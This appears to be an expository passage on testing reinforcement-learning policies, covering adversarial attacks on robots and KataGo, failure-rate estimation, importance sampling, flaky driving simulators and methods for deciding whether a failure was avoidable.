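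Gu and colleagues tested agents with both random noise and attacks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially for agents that had trained without noise. On another simulated robot, false observations chosen by a language model did more damage than uniform noise.

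The verdict on a policy can depend heavily on the chosen inputs. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), a humanoid robot reached its goal in all 8 undisturbed episodes, but attacks disrupted 30 of 40 other episodes. Some attacks made the robot fall by falsifying sensor readings or injecting motor commands.

Adding defences did not restore the robot's performance. It reached the goal in only 25 of 120 episodes that combined an attack with a defence. Thirty of those episodes used attacks that had done no harm without a defence, and the robot still failed in 16 of them. It had succeeded in all 8 episodes with a defence and no attack, so testing the attacks and defences separately would have missed those 16 failures.

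Results like these are hard to compare across papers. *RoAd-RL* (2026) attributes this to custom code and inconsistent test procedures, and offers a shared library of attacks, defences and measurements. The library makes tests repeatable, but testers can't learn from it which disturbances a particular truck or robot will meet.

### The dispute over KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game ends when both pass in a row. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

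Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training it could run KataGo's network on any position, which is more access than a strict black-box tester has. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when that network played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train that network.

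The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains how the attacker won. The attacker takes a corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them but passes. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for territory it has not cleared of enemy stones, so the attacker wins with the points from its corner.

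Go players were not impressed by the attack, because in a human game the players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would win. Several commenters in the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* said that the attack exploited a scoring technicality that KataGo had never trained for.

One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules and that its network receives the current set as an input. KataGo would not have won the published games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. One critic checked the definitions and withdrew the objection.

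But another objection still holds. A little search is usually enough for KataGo to avoid a losing pass, and people rarely run it with less. Wang and colleagues' own results support this. The attacker won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits, although it won 88% with a method that fully simulated KataGo's search and took much more computation.

Whether the first attack exposes a functional fault therefore depends on how people will use KataGo. If it always searches, or if humans always settle the score, a tester can reasonably leave the attack out. If the network will play unaided under Tromp-Taylor rules, the losses count. (Strictly speaking, KataGo with search and KataGo without it are different policies, since they can choose different moves in the same position.)

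Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a new attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack doesn't depend on the rule for scoring dead stones, because the attacker removes KataGo's stones from the board during play.

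The new attacker beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

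These losses are functional failures because KataGo received unaltered board positions, all reached through legal moves. A tester has little reason to exclude opponents who play this way, since KataGo is meant to beat opponents and a human can play the strategy by hand on a public server.

KataGo's developer then added a defence, starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the resulting networks and against two defences of their own: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

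| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (network of December 2023) | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (network of December 2023) | "gift", which does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (network of May 2024) | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
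| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 visits instead of 512. The cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, as *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, reports. But none of the three defences stopped every new attacker, and the newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. (Most of the attacks still involve a ring, so they may not all expose different faults.)

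Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a result that looks more promising. They trained two Go networks on human games, one with the usual design and one with transformer layers mixed into it. Over 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original cyclic attacker beat the standard network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91%. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, so this result is weak evidence of how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

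In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer gave a probability of more than 70% that the cause was a combination of the network's design, which favours local patterns, and a shortage of rings in the training games. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the first part of this explanation. The second part fits Tseng and colleagues' suspicion that the problem lies in self-play, where a program trains only against copies of itself. If those copies never build rings, KataGo gains little from learning about them.

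### How the input distribution sets the failure rate

A tester can learn from a list of allowed inputs what can happen, but not how often. The truck's original policy fails from one of eleven standing starts, the one at 2. If all eleven are equally likely, its failure rate is 1/11, or about 9%. If half of all trips start at 2, the rate is at least 50%, and if every trip starts at 0, it is zero.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define the failure rate in a way that makes this dependence explicit:

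p = E[c(X, Z)]

X is the initial condition, drawn from a stated distribution P_X, and Z is all the randomness in the agent and the environment. The function c is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate depends on P_X, so it is incomplete when quoted without that distribution.

They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. The typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting conditions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

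Uesato and colleagues found failures much faster by using records from the agent's training. Earlier versions of an agent fail more often, so the researchers trained a network on these records to predict which initial conditions lead to failure. They then drew many candidates from P_X and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent failed. The table shows the median, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes.

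| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Every candidate came from P_X, so these are all failures on allowed inputs, with no false readings or added pushes. But the method needs the training records and assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions.

The search picks dangerous starts on purpose, so finding a failure in 33 episodes doesn't mean that the agent fails once in 33 in normal use. To recover the normal failure rate, the standard correction multiplies each result by p_X(x)/q(x), the probability of the start in normal use divided by its probability in the test.

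Suppose the truck's tester starts half of all runs at position 2 and spreads the rest evenly over the other ten positions. About half of the runs fail. Weighting each failure by (1/11)/(1/2) = 2/11 gives the correct failure rate, 1/2 × 2/11 = 1/11. With a similar correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

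The correction is only as accurate as P_X. The researchers knew P_X in these experiments because it was part of the simulated task, but someone testing a real robot has to estimate it. A robot that often starts from an unusual pose could fail much more often than once in 110,000 attempts.

### Writing down the allowed inputs

A tester should write down the allowed inputs before running any tests, in enough numerical detail for someone else to reproduce them. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) is a good example of how to specify disturbances. It lists eight, including 1% and 3% noise on observations, forces of 5 and 10 newtons on the robot's torso, and gravity at 110% of normal. Each disturbance begins at episode 15 of 50, so the first 14 episodes provide a baseline.

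A statement for the truck could look like this:

- **Start:** at rest at a whole-number position from 0 to 10, all equally likely.
- **Environment:** a level track that ends at 10.
- **Observations:** the speed reading is exact, and the position reading may be off by up to 1 unit at any step.
- **Actions:** every command takes effect immediately.
- **Other agents:** none.

Under this statement the policy can fail from 0, 2 and 3, but with an exact sensor it fails only from 2. If the position reading could be off by 2 units, the policy could fail from any start between 0 and 4. For a robot that takes instructions in words, the statement should also cover how people may phrase them.

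The statement is probably too wide if no policy could pass some of the tests, such as one that starts a truck at position 9 with speed 3. It is also probably too wide if the tests contain readings that no real sensor would produce.

The set of inputs is also too wide if it gives an attacker so much power that the attack is pointless. Wang and colleagues criticize another attack on KataGo for this reason. The attack adds two moves to the board before KataGo plays, but anyone who can force KataGo to make a particular move could make it resign.

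A statement that is too narrow is harder to notice because the test results look good. One sign is that the allowed inputs are exactly the ones the policy trained on, and another is that failures begin just outside the limits. A truck never fails if it always starts from 0 and its sensor is exact, but it runs off the track if the sensor reads 1 too low at position 6.

A repaired policy can pass the old tests and still fail on slight variations of them. After KataGo began training on ring positions, its May 2023 network won all 50 games against the original cyclic attacker at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new defence, and it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now searched 4,096 visits per move.

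## Reaching a verdict when outcomes are random

The list of allowed inputs for the truck was based on the assumption that every command takes effect immediately. Suppose instead that each brake command has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the speed unchanged, while acceleration and the sensors still work perfectly. Starting from rest at 0, the original policy still reaches position 6 at speed 3 after three steps, but what happens next depends on whether the brakes work.

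| Brake commands from position 6 | Positions | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| first one fails | 6, 9, then 11 or 12 | 0.1 | overrun |
| works, fails | 6, 8, 10, then 11 or 12 | 0.09 | overrun |
| works, works, fails, fails | 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0.0081 | overrun |
| any other sequence | stops at 9 or 10 | 0.8019 | safe |

The policy now overruns with probability 0.198, although it passes when the brakes work. Whether it "fails from 0" depends on whether the tester means that it fails under one fixed seed, more often than some limit, or in the worst case.

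### Three readings of "the policy fails here"

If the test case includes a random seed, the seed determines which brake commands fail, and the verdict is the same every time. Betten and colleagues use this reading, which lets a developer replay a failure exactly but requires a simulator that takes all its randomness from the seed.

The drawback is that the result from a single seed depends on chance. This policy passes on about 80% of seeds, but a tester who tries 20 seeds has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. With enough seeds, a search will find a failure in any policy that can fail.

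A fixed seed can also make a worse policy look like a repair. Suppose the simulator draws one random number per step, and under a certain seed only a brake command at step 4 would fail. The original policy brakes at step 4 and overruns. A second policy holds its speed once, at position 1, reaches position 7 at step 4, brakes from step 5 and stops at 10. It passes on this seed but overruns 27% of the time across all seeds.

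Some policies are themselves random. Betten and colleagues make such a policy deterministic by always taking its most likely action. This keeps the test repeatable, but the policy being tested is no longer the original one. If the truck's policy braked with probability 0.6 at position 6 and accelerated with probability 0.4, the tester would only see it brake there.

Under the second reading, the policy fails from a start if its probability of failure there exceeds a limit. The simulator only has to run the same start again with fresh randomness, so the tester doesn't need to control the seed. But the simulated brakes must fail about as often as the real ones, and someone has to choose the limit. With a limit of 20%, the original policy passes from 0 and fails from 1, where it overruns 27% of the time. Averaging over starts can hide a serious problem. The policy overruns in 13.6% of runs over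 the eleven standing starts, which is under the limit, although it overruns every time from 2.

The third reading does not use probabilities. Schmalz and Jain call a policy safe in a state if running it from there can never lead to failure, and they call a state safe if some policy is safe in it. To apply this, a tester needs to know every possible outcome of each action but not how likely each one is, which helps if nobody knows how often the brakes fail. A simulator that only produces sample runs is not enough, because an outcome that has not occurred yet may still be possible.

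In the worst case, the truck's brakes never work. Every moving state is then unsafe, including position 1 at speed 1, so the policy's first acceleration from 0 is already a mistake. The verdict would be the same if the brakes failed only once in a billion commands. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) avoids this problem by extending a worst-case verification method to probabilities, but such a verifier analyses the policy and the environment instead of sampling runs.

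### Why a pure safety condition favours standing still

A slow policy that never exceeds speed 1 and brakes from position 6 onwards overruns only if five brake commands in a row fail, which has probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. But a parked truck never overruns, so if overrunning the end of the track is the only failure condition, no policy beats standing still under any of the three readings.

Making the task part of the condition changes this. The table gives the probability of failure from rest at 0 under three conditions.

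| Policy | Must not pass 10 | Must also reach 6 within 6 steps | Must also reach 8 within 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Slow | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slow policy is by far the best of the three if the truck has to reach 6, but useless if it has to reach 8. Changing the task can reverse the ranking, so the tester has to choose the task carefully.

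In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues state the objective as reaching the goal while avoiding unsafe states. If the truck must also reach a goal, no policy can pass under the worst-case reading, because the truck has to move and any movement is unsafe in the worst case. A tester can still use the worst-case reading by limiting how much may go wrong. If at most four brake commands can fail in a run, the slow policy never overruns, but a single failure can make the original policy overrun.

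### How many runs a verdict needs

The truck's failure probability is easy to calculate, but for most policies the tester has to estimate it from repeated runs. If k of n independent runs fail, the estimated failure rate is p̂ = k/n, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a tester repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the original policy starting from 0, 198 failures in 1,000 runs give an interval from 17.3% to 22.3%. With 20 failures in 100 runs, it widens to between 12% and 28%. The formula is unreliable for very small samples. With 2 failures in 10 runs, it gives a lower limit below zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives 6% to 51%.

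None of these samples is large enough to show whether the policy meets a limit of 20%. Its true rate is 19.8%, which is so close to the limit that telling the two apart would take about 170,000 runs.

The formula is also useless when no run fails, because it gives an interval of zero width. In that case the tester can ask how high the failure rate could be before n clean runs became implausible. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

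p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the slow policy overruns in at most 1 run in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 runs without an overrun.

Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples, enough to see about a hundred failures. The slow policy would need ten million runs.

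Repeated runs can also miss rare failures in other software. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) warns that 5,000 runs of a test would often miss a failure that occurs about once in 10,000 runs. The chance of missing it is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 61%.

The 3/n bound, like any failure rate, holds only for the starts that the tester sampled. If all 300 runs start from rest at 5, the bound does not cover runs that start at 2.

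Even 300 runs can take days. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average in the CARLA driving simulator. At that speed, 300 consecutive runs take about 65 hours.

### Flaky driving simulators

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Tests in driving simulators can be flaky even when the scenario and the random seed stay the same.

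Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this in five combinations of simulator and driving system. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination, or 100 for the slow Transfuser system, and ran every test ten times. The table shows the percentage of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

| Simulator and driving system | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of objects | Reach destination |
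|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, lane-keeping only | 1% | – | – | – |

The two BeamNG rows use the same driver, but the tests in the last row had a single-lane road with no other vehicles, so flakiness depends heavily on what the scenario contains. The percentages are probably too low, because a test that fails one time in twenty has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs.

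Flakiness changes how many failures a tester reports. With Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 tests that broke the distance rule for vehicles when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. Keeping the worst of ten moves towards the worst-case reading, so the resulting count is not comparable to one from single runs.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, also ran each scenario ten times. In CARLA, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they tested a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, and only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The two figures come from different scenarios and drivers, so they don't isolate the effect of the simulator.

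Osikowicz and colleagues count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any rule changes between runs. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others is flaky by this definition, although the car fails every time. The 43.6% therefore does not measure how often pass-or-fail verdicts change. Their rules also cover time-outs and driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic, so a car that stayed parked would not pass.

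They also looked for when two runs of the same scenario first differed. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the first difference appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that it comes from how the simulator sets up a scenario. Small differences then grew. In one scenario, another car overtook and cut in during some runs, causing a severe crash, but stayed behind in others and caused a milder one.

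Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish this unintended randomness from the kind that a simulator's designers add on purpose, such as unpredictable drivers or missing sensor readings. A seed should control the intended kind but may not control the unintended kind, which can come from bugs, rounding or the order in which parallel tasks finish. The distinction also matters for the probability reading, because if a crash depends on which of two computing tasks finishes first, its frequency in the simulator is weak evidence of its frequency on a road.

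The crash itself may still be informative. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, where the streets disappeared. In the others, the driving system behaved unstably or small differences led to different but realistic outcomes. They argue that testers should investigate such cases. By contrast, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and that the researchers discarded them. Discarding flaky tests for the truck with unreliable brakes would remove the start at 0, where the policy overruns one time in five.

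An alternative is to repeat runs. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a preliminary check of at least 30 scenarios, run ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. But repetition cannot reveal errors that a simulator makes consistently. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that runs tests on two simulators and prioritizes the tests on which both agree.

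The randomness can also come from the system under test. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied a robot arm whose policy turns random noise into actions, along with a lift controller and a wheeled robot. They shortened failing tests and checked that the same failure still occurred, using 30 repetitions by default. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

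That makes debugging easier, but a more reliable failure is not necessarily a better test. If the truck's first brake command fails, the truck reaches position 9 at speed 3. A test that starts there fails every time because no policy could pass it.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

If failures are rare, a tester may want to find a plausible one before measuring how often they happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a method for finding the most likely path to a failure. A second agent, also trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the random events in the simulation, and the system under test remains a black box. Lee applied the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions.

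*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where E is the set of failing states and each a is an action of the second agent, not of the policy under test. The simulator has to reset to a chosen state, advance one step at a time, and report both the probability of each step and whether a failure has occurred.

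For the original truck policy, the most likely failure from 0 is that the first brake command fails and the second works too late. This path has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is less than half of the overall failure probability of 0.198.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares adaptive stress testing with ordinary random sampling and with DiFS, which trains a generative model to produce noise that leads to collisions.

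| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | – | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

The search chose noise that would cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not a failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 runs without a collision put the collision rate below about 0.15% under the assumed noise. The assumed noise is a deliberately generous limit on how bad the sensor may be, not a measurement of a real sensor.

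DiFS found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and involved noise that was much more likely to occur. Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing can keep finding the same kind of failure. A tester who wants to find any failure quickly would therefore prefer adaptive stress testing, but one who wants to know which failures are most likely should also try DiFS.

### Estimating small failure probabilities

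Neither search directly gives a failure probability. Importance sampling can estimate one by making failures more common in the test and then reweighting the results, as Uesato and colleagues did with start states. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for simulators that need a lot of computation to run.

For the slow truck policy, suppose the tester raises the chance of a brake failure from 10% to 50%. Five failures in a row then happen in 1 run in 32. Each overrun gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032, so the estimate averages 0.00032/32 = 0.00001, the correct probability. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 3,100 runs instead of ten million.

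This works so well because we know exactly how the slow policy fails. For a complicated system, the tester has to find which random events to make more common. The surrogate in the title is a fast approximation of the simulator that helps find these events. A poor choice of events can miss a whole type of failure and make the estimate too low. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples.

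Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. To overrun, the slow truck must pass 6, then 7, 8, 9 and 10, and it has a 0.1 probability of passing each value once it has passed the earlier ones. If the simulator can restart from a saved state, the tester can estimate the five probabilities separately and multiply them. About 4,500 runs per step, or 22,500 in all, give an error of about 10%.

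*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing self-driving systems, recommends subset simulation for rare but realistic traffic situations. Practitioners told the reviewers they already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables remained a key limitation.

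## Checking that the failure could have been avoided

A failure rate does not show whether a better policy would fail less often. With brakes that fail 10% of the time, the truck overruns in 19.8% of runs from rest at 0 and in 19% of runs from position 9 at speed 2. From rest at 0, a policy that stays put never overruns, so the 19.8% points to a defect. From position 9 at speed 2, braking at every step is the best any policy can do, and the tested policy already does this, so the 19% comes from the brakes.

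Traffic can make a crash unavoidable, and a two-legged robot can get into a position from which it cannot keep its balance. Testers who count every failure against the policy therefore assume that a good policy would never fail. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, object that much earlier testing work rests on this assumption.

### Which failures the truck could have avoided

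With reliable brakes, we can answer the question for the truck exactly. A truck with speed v that brakes at every step moves v − 1 units, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. No other sequence of actions stops it sooner, because any other sequence leaves it at least as fast at every step. A state is therefore safe exactly when

position + speed × (speed − 1)/2 ≤ 10

| State | Left-hand side | What the policy does | Verdict |
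|---|---|---|---|
| at rest at 2 | 2 | overruns | avoidable failure |
| position 4, speed 3 | 7 | overruns | avoidable failure |
| position 9, speed 2 | 10 | stops at 10 | pass |
| position 9, speed 3 | 12 | overruns | unavoidable failure |

The formula depends on knowing exactly how the truck moves and which action best stops it. For most tasks people train a policy to do, nobody has such a formula.

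### A bug as a gap between two values

*Debugging a Policy* turns the idea into a general definition. Let V^π(s) be the value that policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug in π if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

The tester chooses what V measures. To test for failures, the tester sets V to 1 if the run passes and 0 if it fails. Starting at rest from position 2, the truck's policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 1, so the state is a bug. Starting from position 9 at speed 3, both policies get 0, so that state is not a bug.

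V can differ from the quantity the policy learned to maximize. A driving policy is trained for speed as well as safety, but a tester can examine safety alone, because safety is a requirement and nobody expects the policy to be perfectly fast. The choice of V greatly affects the number of bugs. Suppose V is the distance the truck covers if it stays on the track, and 0 if it overruns. The run from rest at 0 then has a value of 9, while a policy that stopped exactly at 10 would get 10. Under this measure, nine of the eleven standing starts are bugs (all except those at 1 and 10), compared with only the start at 2 under the pass-or-fail measure.

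*Debugging a Policy* uses a small example to explain why the definition applies to states and not to single actions. Two connected rooms each have their own exit. Walking into the other room is harmless if the agent then leaves by the exit there, so in each room, some policy takes this action and still gets out. But a policy that takes it in both rooms walks back and forth forever. A tester who checked the actions one by one would find nothing wrong, but the value of each room under this policy shows that the agent never gets out.

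### Why an exact answer is usually out of reach

To confirm a bug with certainty, the tester needs to know something about V*(s), and computing V*(s) means solving the task optimally from s. People mostly train policies for tasks too large to solve this way. *Debugging a Policy* therefore looks for tests that confirm some bugs and may miss others.

As a shortcut, a tester can estimate V*(s). Planning researchers have many fast methods for optimistic estimates, which are never worse than the true best value. These estimates can show that a failure was unavoidable, but not that it could have been avoided. Suppose the truck's brakes were twice as strong and took 2 off the speed at each step. From position 10 at speed 3, the truck would overrun even with these brakes, so it would also overrun with the real ones, and the tester can discard the case. From position 9 at speed 3, the truck would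 stop at 10 with the stronger brakes, but it overruns with the real ones.

An optimistic estimate can thus rule out a bug but cannot confirm one. To confirm a bug, the tester needs a solution that actually works and is better than the policy's own. *Debugging a Policy* also proves that comparing estimates for two different states doesn't help, because any bug confirmed that way could be confirmed from the better solution alone.

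One way to find a better solution with little computation is to change the first few actions and then let the policy take over again. *Debugging a Policy* tries every sequence of up to two actions. From rest at position 2, the truck can accelerate once and then hold its speed, which takes it to position 4 at speed 1. The original policy stops safely at position 7 from there, so its failure from position 2 was avoidable.

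The experiments used neural network policies for standard planning puzzles. In seven of the ten puzzles the agent can repair the effects of anything it does, so every state has a solution and every failure is avoidable. In one of these seven the policy never failed. In the other six, the two-action search recognized between 20% and 98% of the failures, depending on the puzzle. A tester should ask early on whether the agent's actions are reversible, because if they are, the whole problem of avoidability may disappear. (The truck cannot reverse.)

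For three other puzzles, which have dead ends, the researchers wrote special programs to decide whether each state had a solution. The table gives averages per problem.

| Puzzle | States tested | States the policy failed from | Failures that were avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchingBlocksworld | 139 | 131 | 1.1% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 4.6% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% |

The Spanner policy failed from 98% of the test states but apparently had no bugs. The failure rate was high partly because the researchers generated the test states with random walks that favored states where the policy does badly, and these walks often led into dead ends. A search for failures that doesn't check whether they are avoidable has the same bias.

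### Comparing the policy with itself on an easier state

Eniser and colleagues need no second policy to show that a failure could have been avoided. If a policy copes with a hard situation but fails in an easier one, it could have done better in the easier one. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks how the outputs for two inputs compare when the tester doesn't know the right output for either.

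P(π, s) is the probability that policy π fails from state s, and P*(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s. The three definitions below omit the subscript for the failure condition.

- A state s is a bug in π if P(π, s) > P*(s).
- A run from s under random seed r is a seed-bug if π fails in it, but some other policy would succeed from s under the same seed.
- A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy πₛ, there is a policy πₜ that succeeds from t under every seed for which πₛ succeeds from s.

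A seed-bug is not always a bug. For example, suppose a truck can take either of two roads, one with a 1% chance of a landslide and the other with a 50% chance. A policy that takes the first road makes the best choice. If the seed puts a landslide on the first road only, the run is still a seed-bug, because a policy that took the second road would have got through. The two definitions are equivalent when there is no randomness.

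The proof that the comparison works is short. Suppose t relaxes s, and π fails more often from t than from s. Take the best policy for s. By the definition of relaxing, some policy does at least as well from t, so P*(t) ≤ P*(s). Then

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

and t is a bug in π. The argument for seed-bugs is even simpler. If π succeeds from s under seed r, some policy succeeds from t under the same seed, so a failure of π from t under r is a seed-bug.

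For the truck, a standing start at 2 relaxes a standing start at 3. Any sequence of actions that keeps the truck on the track from 3 also keeps it on the track from 2, because the truck is always one unit further back. The policy stops at 7 when it starts from 3 but overruns when it starts from 2. A tester can conclude from these two runs that the failure from 2 was avoidable, without using the stopping formula or seeing a policy that passes from 2.

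The relation depends on the failure condition. If the truck must also reach position 8 within six steps, starting further back is no longer easier in every respect, so the proof doesn't apply to these two starts. A later deadline or a longer track would still be easier.

#### Three games

Eniser and colleagues tried the method on three simulated games. In Highway, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without hitting slower or faster traffic. Removing a car ahead makes the game easier, and adding one at a safe distance makes it harder. In LunarLander, lowering the ground gives the spacecraft more time to land. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain, and smoothing the terrain makes the task easier.

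The program first collects varied test states by having the agent take random walks, and keeps only states that are far enough from those it already has. If the policy fails from a state, the program runs it from up to 500 slightly harder versions of that state. One success under the same seed proves that the original failure was a seed-bug. The changes have to be small, because a policy that fails from a state will rarely succeed from a much harder one.

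Highway is simple enough for an exact calculation, so the researchers could count what the comparisons missed. The figures are averages over eight 24-hour runs.

| | Found by comparison | Found by exact calculation | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-bugs | 71.2 | 79.8 | 89% |
| Bugs | 553.2 | 588.7 | 94% |

The program finds fewer seed-bugs than bugs because it tries only one seed per state when looking for seed-bugs, and the policy often happens to pass under that seed. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) gives slightly better figures for the same study, 73.5 of 82.0 seed-bugs and 631.6 of 650.1 bugs.

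Enişer describes how the researchers tested whether a policy's crashes in LunarLander were avoidable. For each state from which the policy crashed, a program spent up to 15 minutes going through everything the spacecraft could have done. It showed that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so a tester who reported every crash as a bug would have been wrong at least half the time.

The comparisons did much better. Of the seed-bugs they found in LunarLander, 98% were also bugs when the researchers compared failure probabilities over many seeds. This makes the seed-bug test a good first filter, especially since Enişer reports that it takes about 0.6 seconds per state in LunarLander, compared with 10.1 seconds for the full comparison.

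The full comparison is subject to sampling error, which the proof does not cover. The proof uses exact probabilities, but the program estimates each one from 50 runs. If a policy's true failure rate is 20% from both a state and a harder version of it, the harder version will look safer by chance in about 45% of independent comparisons. The program can try up to 500 harder versions, and it stops at the first that looks safer. Enişer leaves confidence bounds on these estimates to future work. Without them, a reported bug is less reliable the closer the two estimates are.

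#### What the comparison misses

This method can find faults only in a policy that succeeds from at least one start. For example, a truck that accelerates at every step overruns from all eleven standing starts, although it would have been safe from each of them if it had stayed parked. The method cannot show that these failures were avoidable, because there is no harder start from which the truck stays on the track. The method works best on good policies with isolated weaknesses.

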